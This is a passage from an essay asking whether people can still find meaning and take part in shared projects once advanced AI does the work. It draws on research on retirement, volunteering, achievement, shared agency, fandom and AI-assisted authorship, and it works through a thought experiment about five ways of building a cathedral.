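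Retired and unemployed people both lack jobs, but they fare very differently. Chan and colleagues identify three factors that affect how well people do without work: whether they chose to stop, whether they have other sources of what work gave them, and what the people and institutions around them expect and provide. Choice makes a difference even among retirees. Between 20% and 30% feel that illness, redundancy or family duties forced them to retire, and their wellbeing declines much as it does among the unemployed. In a study of mothers, those who stayed at home but wanted a job were worse off than all the others, including those who worked out of financial necessity and would have preferred to be at home.

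The effect of other people's expectations is clearest in people who go from being unemployed to being retired. In a German study, their satisfaction with life rose significantly when they retired, though they still had no job, their income and daily routine stayed practically the same, and they contributed no more to society than before. The only change was that nobody now expected them to be looking for work. At least some of the misery of unemployment therefore comes from failing to meet a standard, and a society in which nobody had a job might drop that standard. Consistent with this, a British study found that unemployment hurt people less when their partners, or others in their region, were also out of work. But the increase in deaths after job loss is greater where local unemployment is high, so shared unemployment isn't harmless.

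Contented retirees show that people can be happy after they stop contributing, but most of them worked first, so they are limited evidence about how people would feel if they could never contribute. A retired nurse can look back on the patients she helped, and many people think of retirement as something one earns. Children born after AGI would have no career to look back on. The nurse also lives in a society where other people, rather than AI, still run the hospitals.

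AGI might leave everyone free to do research but make it impossible for anyone to contribute to it. The physicist could keep her office and her hours. Nobody would have dismissed her, but she would not have chosen for her work to stop mattering. The findings on forced retirement may therefore fit her case better than those on voluntary retirement, though nobody in those studies had kept everything else about their job and lost only the chance to contribute.

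### What people would do without the need for pay

Another approach is to ask people what they would do if they no longer needed their wages. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, reports a survey of 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, which the research organisation More in Common carried out with support from Google DeepMind. He asked workers what share of their current salary they would need as a guaranteed income to quit. About 75% said they would quit for their full salary or less, but 20% said they would not quit even for 120% of it.

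Jacobs also sorted workers by what they cared about most in a job. A third put purpose, learning or contributing to society first, 26% pay and benefits, 23% company and belonging, and 17% status. These proportions barely differed between rich and poor. In the purpose group, 23% turned down every offer, compared with 14% of those who put pay first. If they lost their jobs and received a basic income, 57% of the purpose group said they would volunteer or care for others, but so did 46% of those who put pay first.

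The size of the purpose group depends partly on how Jacobs resolved ties. About a third of the people he classified gave their top score to two or three motives, and he placed them according to whichever of those motives fewer workers rated that highly. He therefore put people who gave full marks to both purpose and pay in the purpose group. Jacobs says his statistical models give consistent results without this rule, but the share who put purpose first might well be lower. The category also combines contributing to society with personal fulfilment and learning, which people could have after AGI without contributing anything. The Indian respondents were unusually urban and educated, and all the choices were hypothetical.

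Lottery winners face a real choice, and most keep working. Chan and colleagues report that between 85% and 89% of winners in American and Swedish studies went on working, even though the average prize in one of the American studies was $7.2 million. However, winners who keep working get both the prize and the wage. Jacobs offered people an income on condition that they leave their jobs, so anyone who turned down an offer equal to their full salary would be working for no financial gain. A quarter of workers say they would do this, which is arguably more impressive. Many of those who would quit may also want different work rather than none. In the latest British Social Attitudes Survey, which The Irish Times' *No, people have not fallen out of love with work* (2026) describes, only 4% of people said they would prefer not to work at all.

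The same survey found that 73% of British workers considered their jobs useful to society in 2025, up from 54% in 1989. If AGI took over useful work, most workers would therefore lose work they consider useful, whereas few would lose a part in a large project.

The jobs most exposed to automation may no longer be the least satisfying ones. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares estimates of automation for 417 occupations with ratings of satisfaction and meaning from the salary website Payscale. In estimates from 2013, the jobs most open to automation were the less satisfying ones. In estimates from 2023, which take account of generative AI, the relationship weakens or even reverses, and teachers, therapists and senior executives are among those exposed. These estimates measure which tasks AI could do, not how many jobs have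 been lost. But a job may become less rewarding before anyone loses it, as in an economic model by Joshua Gans described in SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026).

### War, disaster and national wealth

If taking part in a common cause gives life meaning, people should do better when they gain one, even in terrible conditions. The sociologist Émile Durkheim reported in *Suicide* (1897) that suicides fell in several European countries during wars and political upheavals. He thought a shared danger draws people together and makes them think less about themselves and more about the common cause.

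Before the Second World War, British officials expected air raids to cause mental breakdown on a huge scale. In his official history, *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), Richard Titmuss found that the wave of psychiatric patients never came and that suicides fell. The American sociologist Charles Fritz, who had studied the effects of wartime bombing, argued in his 1961 essay *Disasters and Mental Health* that disasters can be good for people's mental health because everyone shares the danger, the jobs that need doing are obvious, and almost anybody can help.

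Falling suicide figures in wartime are weak evidence that a common cause prevents suicide. War also puts the unemployed to work, and unemployment raises the risk of suicide. It sends many young men abroad, where civilian statistics don't cover them, and makes it harder to keep records at home. Some distressed people may have avoided doctors because they thought others had it worse. For natural disasters, a 2013 review by Kõlves, Kõlves and De Leo, *Natural disasters and suicidal behaviours*, found that suicide fell after some and rose after others, sometimes only after a delay.

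Even if the common cause did help, it is unclear whether people had to take part in the war effort to benefit or only had to identify with it. Some Londoners drove ambulances or watched for fires, while others sat in shelters and listened to the news, and wartime totals count them all together. Experiments on pride in a group's success examine this difference more directly.

A peacetime programme offers a slightly better comparison. During the Great Depression, the United States' Civilian Conservation Corps employed young men in environmental conservation. It resembled James's "army enlisted against Nature" about as closely as any country's programme has, though joining was voluntary. Chan and colleagues cite research by Aizer and others, who found that taking part lengthened the men's lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6%. It also made them taller, which suggests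 that some of the benefit came from regular meals. The same researchers found similar results for Job Corps, a later programme that trains disadvantaged young people for ordinary jobs. Job Corps has no grand common task, so the common task may not have been what helped the men in the earlier programme. Still, longevity and earnings are indirect measures of whether the men found their work meaningful.

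Comparisons between countries also don't support the idea that great national projects make people's lives meaningful. Oishi and Diener (2014), in *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life Than Residents of Wealthy Nations*, used Gallup polls from 132 countries. People in rich countries were considerably more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor countries were more likely to say that their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Rich countries run most of the world's space programmes and particle accelerators. If merely belonging to a society with such projects gave people much meaning, people in rich countries would probably be the ones more likely to say their lives had it.

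The finding also counts against the view that abundance alone will give people meaning. Part of the explanation is that people in poor countries are more religious, and a religion can itself be a very large shared project. They may also depend more on their relatives and neighbours, which would fit the idea that being needed matters. But the comparison rests on a single question that people in different cultures may understand differently, and a difference between countries doesn't show what would happen to a particular person if their country grew rich.

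### The missing comparison

In nearly all of these cases, people lost or gained a contribution along with something else. The Marienthal weavers lost their wages and their standing, the refugees gained a scarce job, and wartime Londoners had a common enemy. To isolate the effect of taking part, researchers would need a real project that people care about and that can use unskilled help, such as a national survey of insects. They would pay all the volunteers equally and assign them at random to one of four groups:

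- Contributors would collect and identify insects, and the survey would have gaps without them.
- Duplicators would do the same work for the same hours in the same sort of company, knowing that automatic traps had already supplied the records.
- Helpers would do something useful for particular people, such as driving patients to hospital.
- Followers would receive regular news of the survey and its discoveries but do nothing for it.

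If contributors did better than duplicators, the most likely reason would be that the survey really depended on them, since both groups would have the same activity, routine and company. If contributors did no better than helpers, a large project would seem to offer nothing beyond ordinary usefulness. The followers' results would show how well people do as an audience.

The researchers would have to ask about meaning and purpose as well as mood and depression. They should also measure beforehand how much each volunteer cares about insects, because on Wolf's account the benefit should go mainly to those who love the subject, and an average over everyone could hide a large effect on a few. Some volunteers should choose their own group, to show how much choice matters. The study should run for years, because people could enjoy a new job for eight weeks even if it couldn't give their lives meaning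 in the long run.

Even then, a duplicator would go home to a world in which other people still did science, and no trial could change that. AI may take over science one field at a time. If a research funder guaranteed scientists their salaries and posts during this change, researchers could compare those whose central problem AI had solved with those in neighbouring fields where it had not. The first group would keep their income, colleagues and titles and lose little except their contribution. Researchers could also usefully follow their students who entered the field after AI had taken it over, to see whether people miss a part they never expected to have.

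## When has someone taken part rather than watched?

In the insect survey, contributors and followers would be easy to tell apart. AI will make other cases harder to classify, because it can take over all of a job or only some of it. Suppose that a town gets a cathedral, the same one down to the last stone, in one of five ways:

- By hand: masons and labourers build it with chisels, ropes and muscle.
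- With power tools: people build it using tower cranes, power saws and drawing software.
- Under foremen: robots run by an AI do the building, while human foremen direct them, inspect the work and order changes.
- On commission: the townspeople tell an AI what sort of cathedral they want, and it designs and builds one.
- Unasked: an AI predicts that the town would like a cathedral and puts one up without consulting anybody.

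People clearly took part in building the cathedral made by hand, and not in the one built without anyone asking for it. To judge the other cases, we need to know what doing the work adds beyond a good result.

### Nozick's machines

In *The Experience Machine*, an excerpt from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagines a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing that whatever you experienced, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, was really happening. Every two years you would come out briefly to choose your next two years of experiences.

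Nozick thinks people would refuse to plug in for life, for three reasons. They want to do things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years isn't brave or kind or anything else in particular. And they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people could construct. Few of us would want our own children to live like the man Nozick describes in *The Examined Life* (1989), who is happy only because he doesn't know that the critics snicker at his art, his partner is unfaithful and his children detest him.

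If Nozick is right, there is more to a good life than how it feels, but that settles little about the cathedrals. Unlike the tank, each of the five towns has a real cathedral, and the people praying there can know who built it. Someone could refuse the tank because she wants real buildings and true beliefs, and still be content with a cathedral that an AI built unasked. Nozick asks in a parenthesis why we want to do things rather than merely experience them, but he does not pursue the question.

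Nozick's less famous result machine comes closer to the spectator problem. It produces in the world any result you would have produced, and it adds your "vector input", roughly your share of the push, to any joint activity. With such a machine, a mason could stay in bed while his stones appeared in the wall, cut just as he would have cut them. The cathedral would be no worse, and nobody would be under any illusion about it. Nozick still finds machines of this kind disturbing because of "their living of our lives for us". Perhaps, he says, we want to live our lives ourselves, in contact with reality.

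Nozick's machine would produce the same results as a person's own work, so a mason who would rather cut the stones himself must value something about doing it. Nozick offers no evidence that people would refuse the machine, and most would surely let it do their tax returns. Refusing would also do little harm, since the mason would lose some sleep but the town would get the same cathedral on the same day. AGI, however, would produce better results than people would, and sooner, so refusing its help in medicine might mean leaving patients untreated. A doctor who values her work enough to refuse Nozick's machine might not value it nearly enough to refuse AGI.

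In his later book, Nozick says people want contact with reality through exploring it, responding to it, altering it and creating something new. A visitor to a cathedral built by an AI can still explore it and be moved by it, but a spectator doesn't alter anything or create anything new.

### What makes something an achievement

The philosopher Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes more exactly what the mason in bed misses. She defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. The product need not be worth anything. She says that being on top of Everest has no value in itself, but climbing there is an achievement, whereas arriving by helicopter hardly is. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying shoelaces can be an achievement for a man with one arm. The competence requirement excludes people who are hopelessly confused about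 what they are doing, but it leaves room for luck, as in the development of penicillin. In a passage from her book quoted in Epoché Magazine, Bradford also requires the right sort of understanding of the final product.

Bradford thinks achievements are good because they exercise capacities characteristic of human beings. Difficulty exercises the will, and competence exercises reason. A review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that will and reason have to work together. Doing one thing that takes a lot of will and then another that takes a lot of reasoning does not have the same value.

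By this standard, using a tower crane differs from taking the helicopter. The crane spares people the hauling, but they still have to design a vault and make it stay up, which is hard. When robots build the cathedral, the foremen can claim an achievement only if directing the robots is difficult and they understand the building well enough to catch mistakes. A foreman who approves whatever the AI proposes is like the helicopter passenger. The townspeople who commission a cathedral may also have achieved an agreement, if they argued for ten years over whether to have one, but that is a different achievement from building it.

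Bradford's account of achievement does not require anyone to need the product. She points out that people bake bread and brew beer when they could easily get better. Masons who built a copy of the cathedral by hand, next door to one an AI had already supplied, would achieve as much as if theirs were the only one. So plenty of achievement could survive AGI. If AI cured the disease a scientist was studying, she could still work out the cure without looking up the answer, which would be difficult and take competence. She may have lost something else, but she could still achieve something in Bradford's sense.

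### The achievement gap

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that automation will make achievement at work scarcer. Building on Bradford and on research about praise, they say an achievement is greater when its output is more valuable, when the person played a large part in producing that output and not just by luck, when it took her more effort or time, and when she acted voluntarily. They think automation threatens all of these except voluntariness.

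If a machine replaces a worker entirely, the worker loses whatever achievement the job offered. Danaher and Nyholm focus more on people who still work alongside machines. Those who maintain the machines become like a musician's road crew, who make the concert possible but do not perform. Those who carry out a machine's plans, like Amazon warehouse staff following a route from an algorithm, lose the chance to use their own judgement. Supervisors do best, but such jobs go mostly to an elite few, and even supervisors may have little to do with the result. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, surprised its programmers, who could not take credit for its particular moves. The foremen at the cathedral could be in the same position if the AI comes up with a new kind of vault that none of them would have thought of. They would have supervised the work, but they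 would not be responsible for what makes it marvellous.

Their complaint about following orders applies to more work than they seem to intend. Most labourers on a medieval cathedral presumably carried out a master mason's plan and had little say in it. If following somebody else's plan stops work from being an achievement, then the labourers' work wasn't an achievement either, and an AI that drew up the plans would only be taking the master mason's place.

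Danaher and Nyholm also concede that less effort doesn't always mean less achievement, since finding an easier way to do something can itself be an achievement. Whoever invented the crane deserves admiration for it. They add that people can't earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. This counts against trying to restore achievement by, for example, making a mason work with one hand, although arbitrary difficulty does seem to make achievement possible in games.

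A published reply, *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, accepts that automation threatens achievement but finds the talk of "gaps" much less worrying, because it rests on several conceptual ambiguities. One is whether automation removes achievement from particular jobs or leaves fewer achievements in working life as a whole. If a stonecutter loses his trade to robots and his daughter gets a better job designing them, he has still suffered a loss, but there may be as much achievement overall as before. That would be little comfort after AGI, because AI would design the robots too.

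As remedies, Danaher and Nyholm suggest that employers could put more emphasis on skill, independence and good company, or that people could look for achievement outside work. People could also add the finishing touches to what machines make, as when workers carve distinctive markings into factory furniture. Danaher and Nyholm also suggest that asking what each worker achieved may be too individualistic, since many of the greatest human achievements were collective. They worry that talk of teams will not convince people in marginal jobs unless their tasks feel somehow essential to the whole. But building a cathedral takes many people, so any account of taking part in it has to explain what makes their work something they do together.

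### Acting together

People can do the same thing at the same time without doing it together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* recounts an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which people scattered around a park run to the same shelter because it has started to rain. Dancers could make the same movements as part of a performance. Searle holds that only the dancers act together, and that their intentions make the difference.

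The philosopher Michael Bratman has worked out in detail what such people have to intend. Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, explains his account using a couple who cook dinner. They share an intention to cook if they meet three conditions:

- Each intends that the two of them cook dinner.
- Each intends that this happen because of both their intentions, and through detailed plans that fit together.
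- All of this is common knowledge between them.

Each condition rules out something that falls short of cooking together. If I only had to intend that we cook, it would count as cooking together if I grabbed your hands and chopped the vegetables with them. If our detailed plans didn't have to fit, it would count even if I secretly poured wine into the measuring cup you had filled with water for the pan. To act on the shared intention, the couple must also respond to each other's plans and actions as they go. Two singers who plan a duet together but use their watches to know when to come in don't do this, so Bratman would not count the singing as something they do together.

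Two masons working on the same arch could meet these conditions, but a cathedral's whole workforce could not, especially if the work took a century, because masons who have died can't respond to anyone. Shapiro, a legal philosopher, makes a similar point about large companies. Most people at Microsoft don't know who most of the others are, and many may not care whether the company succeeds. Intending "that we build this" also seems to require being able to settle, by your own decision, that everyone will work together, and nobody at Microsoft can do that.

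Christopher Kutz, who writes about complicity in wrongdoing, requires less. According to Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, he thinks all collective action rests on "participatory intentions", which are individuals' intentions to act for the sake of a collective end. If I buy the wine and you buy the cheese so that we can have a picnic, each of us has one. Each of us is then among those who can say "We did it" about the picnic, though neither of us alone can say "I did it". Kutz calls this inclusive authorship.

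Shapiro thinks even this is too demanding. In his example, Abel pays Baker to scrape the old paint off his house and Charlie to put on the new. Baker intends to scrape as Abel tells him, but he will be paid whatever happens, so he doesn't care whether the house gets painted and doesn't mind when Charlie threatens to quit. Yet if Charlie stays and finishes, Shapiro says, Baker and Charlie have intentionally painted the house together.

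Shapiro holds that a group acts together when its members share a plan for what it does, each intentionally follows his part, they settle their disputes peacefully and openly, and all this is common knowledge. The result must also come about because of the plan and because they followed it. A plan is shared if someone designed it at least partly for these people to carry out together and all of them accept it, which includes letting the others do their parts. Nobody has to know the whole plan, and some members can direct others. Friends who choose one of themselves as captain and sail to Nova Scotia are still sailing together, although the captain gives the orders.

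This account covers a medieval labourer who hauls stone for his wages and has never seen a drawing of the building. It would apparently also cover labourers who follow an AI's plan, because Baker and Charlie would still be painting the house together if Abel were an AI. Such workers would take part even if Danaher and Nyholm are right that they would achieve little. People who commission a cathedral from an AI share a plan to order it, but none of them takes part in building it.

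It is harder to say how much the workers have to care about the project. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a physics student who is funded because the United States wants to win the space race. She researches rockets and teaches undergraduates, but she does not care about the space race at all. The encyclopedia suggests that she lacks the commitment that shared activity arguably requires. Pauer-Studer reports a very similar case from Kutz. Miriam, who has pacifist leanings, does research that the Defense Department funds and that will probably be used in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that what she does makes no sense unless she has accepted a part in the larger project.

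The two verdicts differ partly because they serve different purposes. Kutz wants to know whom to hold responsible, and it would be too easy to escape responsibility by not caring. For the spectator problem, it seems best to count the student as taking part in the space race as long as she knows what her work contributes to. Taking part would then mean contributing by one's own actions, knowing that one does so with others. But taking part wouldn't by itself make her life more meaningful, since on Wolf's account she would also have to love what she was contributing to.

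### One worker among hundreds of thousands

Someone could object that if taking part requires so little, it was never worth much. Hundreds of thousands of people worked on the Moon landings. If a seamstress who worked on the spacesuits had stayed at home, somebody else would have sewn her seams, and the astronauts would have landed on the same day. She made almost no difference, so it is hard to see what AI would take from her by doing the sewing.

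The objection conflates having a small share with being replaceable. A small share is not a serious problem. A mason who cut one block in a hundred thousand still cut that block, and he can show it to his grandchildren. Being replaceable is more troubling, because someone else would have cut the block if he hadn't.

Kutz (2010), in *Complicitous Accountability*, argues that every airman who took part in the firebombing of Dresden is implicated in it. There were about 8,000 of them, and the city would still have burned if any one of them had stayed behind. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an online commentary, compares these men with someone who was at home in Iowa. The airmen have a lasting moral connection to the firestorm that he lacks, and we would think something was wrong with an airman who didn't care about the firestorm because his own part hadn't changed the number of deaths. If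 people can share the blame for what they do together without individually making a difference, perhaps they can share the credit too.

But credit may be harder to share than blame. Pauer-Studer notes that people facing blame tend to play down their part. People claiming credit are tempted to play theirs up, so we have reason to ask more of them. Someone who brings a sandbag to a flood wall that is already finished means well, but he would be exaggerating if he said "we saved the town". Credit seems to require that a person's work contributed to the result, not only that they meant it to.

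The seamstress meets that requirement because her seams were in the spacesuit. Suppose two masons are both ready to cut a keystone and one of them does it. Only he made the keystone, even though the cathedral would have had one just as good without him. So a person can help cause a result that would have happened anyway. This largely answers the objection, because if an AI took over the sewing, nothing of the seamstress's would be in the suit.

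One can also answer the objection by treating the workers as a group. If one mason falls ill and another takes his place, the cathedral is still a human work, and it would not exist if all the masons had stayed at home. If machines replace the masons, neither is true. This answer is appealing but has some difficulties.

The distinction between human and machine work applies to the workforce as a whole, not to any single replacement. If a robot replaces one mason in a thousand, people have still built the cathedral. No particular robot makes it stop being a human work, so no mason can say that his own replacement made the difference. There is still a real difference between a cathedral that people built and one that machines built, even if no sharp line divides them.

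The answer also does little to help the mason who loses his place. He loses his part in this cathedral whether a robot or a man from the next town replaces him. If the man replaces him, he can take some comfort that people are still building cathedrals, provided he identifies with them, and he can look for work on another cathedral. Once machines build all of them, he can't find that work anywhere, and I suspect this matters more to him than whether the first cathedral counts as human.

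It is also unclear why the group whose work counts as "ours" should be all of humanity and only humanity. The townspeople might feel that the cathedral was less theirs if foreigners had built it. And if an AI could accept a plan and follow its part, it might meet Shapiro's conditions for a fellow worker, so a crew of people and AIs would have built the cathedral together. That would not apply to the unasked cathedral, because no people worked on it.

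The hardest case for the answer is one where machines could do the work but aren't used. Suppose people build a whole cathedral by hand while robots that could finish it overnight sit unused. The cathedral is a human work, because people made every part of it. But it no longer really depends on them, because it would have been built just as well without them. In the past, a worker who was easy to replace could still say that the job needed people like her. AGI could make that false even where people still did all the work.

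### Comparing the five cathedrals

All five cathedrals are real, so none of the towns is living in an illusion, as people in Nozick's experience machine would be. The towns differ in what people achieved, whether they built the cathedral together, and whether the result depended on people.

| How the cathedral came about | Did people achieve something difficult by their own competence? | Did people build it together? | Would it have been absent or worse without people? |
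|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| With power tools | Yes, with less toil | Yes | Yes |
| Under foremen | Only the foremen, if directing the robots is hard and they understand the work | The foremen did, by directing it | Only if the AI would have done worse alone |
| On commission | Not in building it, though perhaps in agreeing on it | No, they ordered it together | Yes, because nobody else would have asked for it |
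| Unasked | No | No | No |

The odd result is that the commissioned cathedral may depend on people more than the one with foremen. Without the request there would be no cathedral, whereas the robots might have managed perfectly well without the foremen. Yet the foremen were on the site every day, and the townspeople did nothing after placing the order. Dependence alone therefore can't be what makes someone a participant in the building, or a person who pressed a button once would have a larger part than someone who had worked on it for years. (Whether choosing a goal can be part enough is a larger question, because people could do far more choosing than this town did.)

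Being busy isn't enough to count as taking part either. If the foremen's corrections never improve the building, they are like the duplicators in the insect survey, who do the same work as the contributors but add nothing. The foremen have a real part if they catch a mistake the AI would have missed, such as a window in the wrong place for the morning sun. A highly capable AI would leave few such mistakes to find, so the foremen could keep their jobs long after they had stopped having much of a part in the work.

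### A record from a few days of prompts

The essayist Jack Despain Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, mentions a case somewhere between the foremen and the townspeople. He watched a friend prompt Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to optimise the tool-assisted speedrun of the video game Pokémon Blue. The friend had never run the game, and after a couple of days of prompts he had a new world record. Zhou lists this among several recent experiences that all left him feeling "I don't want this".

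A speedrun is an attempt to finish a game as fast as possible. In a tool-assisted speedrun, the maker uses software to work out the best sequence of button presses in advance, sometimes frame by frame, so nobody has to play well in real time. The skill has always been in the search and planning, which the friend asked Claude to do.

The record is real, and Claude would not have set it that week if the friend hadn't asked. Bradford's conditions are harder for him to meet, because a couple of days is not long to work on a world record, and someone who has never run the game may not understand why the new route is faster. His role depends largely on what he typed. He was a foreman if he tested Claude's routes, saw where they went wrong and suggested what to try next, but he was more like the townspeople who ordered a cathedral if he just kept asking for a faster time.

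Claude also optimised an existing speedrun, and people who knew the game well had presumably worked out its route. If Claude kept much of that route, those people may have contributed more to the new record than the man who holds it.

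## Can owning or identifying replace doing?

Zhou's friend at least typed the prompts for his speedrunning record, but most people will have done nothing toward most of what AI achieves. They can still be connected to a project by owning a share of it, paying for it, benefiting from it or identifying with it. If any of these is as good as doing the work, the spectator problem is less serious than it looks.

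### Shareholders, patrons, beneficiaries and fans

Suppose an AI finds a cure for malaria. A shareholder in the company that runs the AI gets income from the cure, but her dividend would be worth the same if the company sold cigarettes. If her shares carry votes, she also gets some control, although one vote among millions has very little effect, and many small investors hold their shares through a pension fund that votes for them. She gets no credit, since nobody would thank her for the cure, and she may not even know that she owns part of the company.

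A patron pays for a project because he wants it to exist. James Lick, who made a fortune from land in California, left money for a telescope more powerful than any yet built. He died in 1876, twelve years before the observatory opened, and his body now lies beneath the telescope. In 1892 the astronomer Edward Barnard used it to discover a fifth moon of Jupiter. Barnard is credited with the discovery, though the observatory bears Lick's name. Patrons control a project, at least at the start, and get credit for making it possible but not for doing it.

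Lick deserves that credit because money was scarce. He could have spent it on himself, and without his gift the astronomers would have had to wait for another rich man. If AI could build telescopes for next to nothing, giving one to an observatory would matter as little as giving it a pencil. But land, energy and computing power might still be limited, in which case people could give up something they wanted so that a telescope could be built.

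A beneficiary, such as a mother whose son is cured of malaria, gets something far more valuable than a dividend or her name on a building. But she had no control over the project and can take no credit for it, so she will probably feel grateful rather than proud.

Someone who identifies with a project counts its success or failure as her own without having worked on it. She feels pride when it goes well and shame when it goes badly, but she gets no income or control, and it is doubtful whether she deserves any credit. Still, identification looks like the most promising substitute for a part in the work, because AI can't take it away by doing the work better. Football fans, for example, identify with their team and don't mind that the players are better at football than they are.

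### Sharing a team's glory

In *Basking in Reflected Glory*, Cialdini, Borden and colleagues (1976) tested whether students share in the success of their university's football team. On Mondays during the 1973 season, observers in psychology classes at seven American universities counted the students whose clothes showed the university's name or emblem. On average, 8.4% of students wore such clothes. Because this varied widely between universities, the researchers scored each Monday as a fraction of that university's highest Monday. The average score was 0.63 after a win and 0.44 after a loss or a draw. The effect was just as strong after away games, so it probably didn't depend on students believing that their cheering had helped the team win.

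The researchers then telephoned 173 students at a large state university and gave them a short quiz. They told half the students they had done well and half they had done badly, then asked each of them about one of the team's games. When the team had won, 32% of students said something like "we won", but when it had lost, only 18% said "we". This gap was wider among students who thought they had failed the quiz (40% and 14%) and almost disappeared among those who thought they had done well (24% and 22%).

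So people do borrow other people's success, perhaps most of all when they have just failed at something themselves. But most students who thought they had failed still did not say "we" about a win. The finding about "we" may also not be reliable. *Forty years of BIRGing* (2016) repeated both studies and did not reproduce it, though it did find that students were more than twice as likely to wear the university's clothes after a win.

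Cialdini and colleagues think that people bask in reflected glory largely to look good to others, and that this works best when the others can't claim the same connection. Californians, for example, boast about their weather to people from elsewhere rather than to one another. A third study gave this some support. The effect seemed clearer when the caller came from off campus, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. If they are right, identifying with AI's achievements might be less satisfying than identifying with a team, because everyone could claim the same connection to achievements that belonged to all of humanity.

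Wearing a sweatshirt on a Monday is also weak evidence that someone's life is meaningful. These studies show that people like to associate themselves with a winner, but they did not measure how much difference the association made to those people.

### What Apollo gave the people who watched it

The Apollo programme is a better test, because it was a large shared project and almost everyone connected with it was a spectator. About 400,000 people worked on it at its peak, or roughly one American in 500. NASA estimates that 650 million people watched the first landing in July 1969, about 1,600 for every worker.

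American taxpayers were also patrons of Apollo, which cost about $25 billion, or roughly $125 for every American, but unlike Lick they had not each chosen to pay. In *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (2003), the historian Roger Launius found that throughout the 1960s most Americans did not think Apollo was worth the cost, except in one poll from around the time of the first landing. Apollo became more popular after it ended. In CBS News polls, fewer than half of Americans in 1979 thought the landings had been worth it, but about seven in ten did in 2009, when many of them were too young to have paid for them.

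People could be proud of Apollo and still object to its cost. The day before Apollo 11 took off, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy brought poor families to the launch site to protest spending on space while Americans went hungry. Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, met him there. According to Paine's memo, Abernathy said he was as proud of the country's achievements in space as anyone.

Many people who had not paid for the Moon landing were proud of it too. Michael Collins, who orbited the Moon while his two crewmates landed, recalled that he had expected people on their world tour to congratulate the Americans, but they told him that "we" had done it, meaning human beings.

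The people who watched Apollo therefore got something from it, including a memory that many kept for life. But their interest faded quickly. In April 1970, less than nine months after the first landing, none of the American networks showed Apollo 13's live broadcast from space. Shortly afterwards an oxygen tank exploded, and people around the world started watching again. People seem to watch most closely when the outcome is in doubt and somebody's life depends on it, and work done by a highly capable AI would seldom create that kind of suspense.

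Pollsters asked people whether Apollo was worth the money, not what it had done for their lives. Nobody seems to have compared the people who watched the landing with the seamstresses who sewed the spacesuits, so although Apollo shows that spectators felt pride, we can't tell from it whether that pride was as good as having a part in the work.

### How much does one have to do?

Doing even a little of the work seems to make people value the result more. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011), in *The IKEA effect*, gave some students a plain storage box to assemble and others the same box ready-made. The builders offered an average of 78 cents to keep theirs, and the others offered 48 cents. In another experiment, people who had folded a paper frog or crane offered 23 cents for it. Other people offered 5 cents for the same creations, and 27 cents for ones that experts had folded.

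Building mattered more than owning in an experiment with small Lego models. Students who built a model bid twice as much for it as for their partner's. Those who were handed a finished model showed no significant preference for their own, and neither did those who built one and then had to take it apart.

Nobody needed the students' labour, since the box was no better than a ready-made one and the paper cranes were worse than the experts'. People can apparently value what they make even when, like the duplicators in the insect survey, they add nothing by making it. This is encouraging, but the experiments involved brief tasks and small sums of money, and liking a box is a much smaller thing than finding one's life meaningful. Norton and colleagues also mention that American housewives in the 1950s accepted instant cake mixes more readily after manufacturers changed the recipe so that the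 cook had to add an egg. The researchers allow that there were probably other reasons. After AGI, people may wonder whether such a small contribution is enough.

*Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) cites research which found that the less of a text people write when they use AI, the less they feel that it is theirs. Psychologists call this feeling psychological ownership. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) defines it as the sense that something is "mine", whoever legally owns it. The paper says this sense can develop through controlling the thing, knowing it intimately and putting something of oneself into it. Owning a few shares in a company involves very little of any of these.

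In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 people wrote an email alone, and a proposal and a cover letter with an AI that suggested one sentence at a time on request. On a seven-point scale, their sense of ownership was 0.85 to 1 point lower for the texts written with AI, though some of that gap may come from comparing different kinds of document. For half the participants, the AI imitated a sample of their own writing. This raised their sense of ownership by 0.43 points, even though they took about five percentage points more of their text from the AI. People can thus feel more like authors while writing less, and an AI that imitated them well might leave them feeling closely involved in work to which they had contributed very little.

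People also report this loss when they recall their own projects. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) asked 250 British adults to recall one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. Agreement with statements such as "This creation reflects who I am" averaged 5.43 out of 7 for the work made alone and 4.15 for the work made with AI. The gap was larger for whether the work contained their love, at 5.60 and 3.92, and much smaller for quality, at 5.38 and 4.92. But people choose when to use AI, and they may keep the work they love most for themselves, so caring less about a project could be a reason for using AI rather than a result of it.

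Some people feel that a work is theirs because they had the idea for it, even if AI carried it out. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe one task they had done with AI that felt like their own and one that did not. Two respondents had long wanted to make children's books or graphic novels but could not draw. When AI supplied the pictures, they felt strongly that the results were theirs. Respondents were sure they could have done the task without AI in 42% of cases where it felt like their own, compared with 63% where it did not. They tended to lose this sense of ownership when they only approved what the AI produced or could not understand it. One said, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." The survey had 52 complete responses, mostly from well-educated people who use AI heavily.

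Being in charge doesn't always produce a feeling of ownership either. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), people who prepared work from a case file felt about equally in control of their decisions with and without AI, but those who used AI felt less ownership of the result. That feeling was weakest in a group that chose which questions to pursue while the AI generated much of the content. The two findings may differ because the researchers had assigned the case file, whereas the would-be authors had wanted their books for years, as one would expect on Wolf's account.

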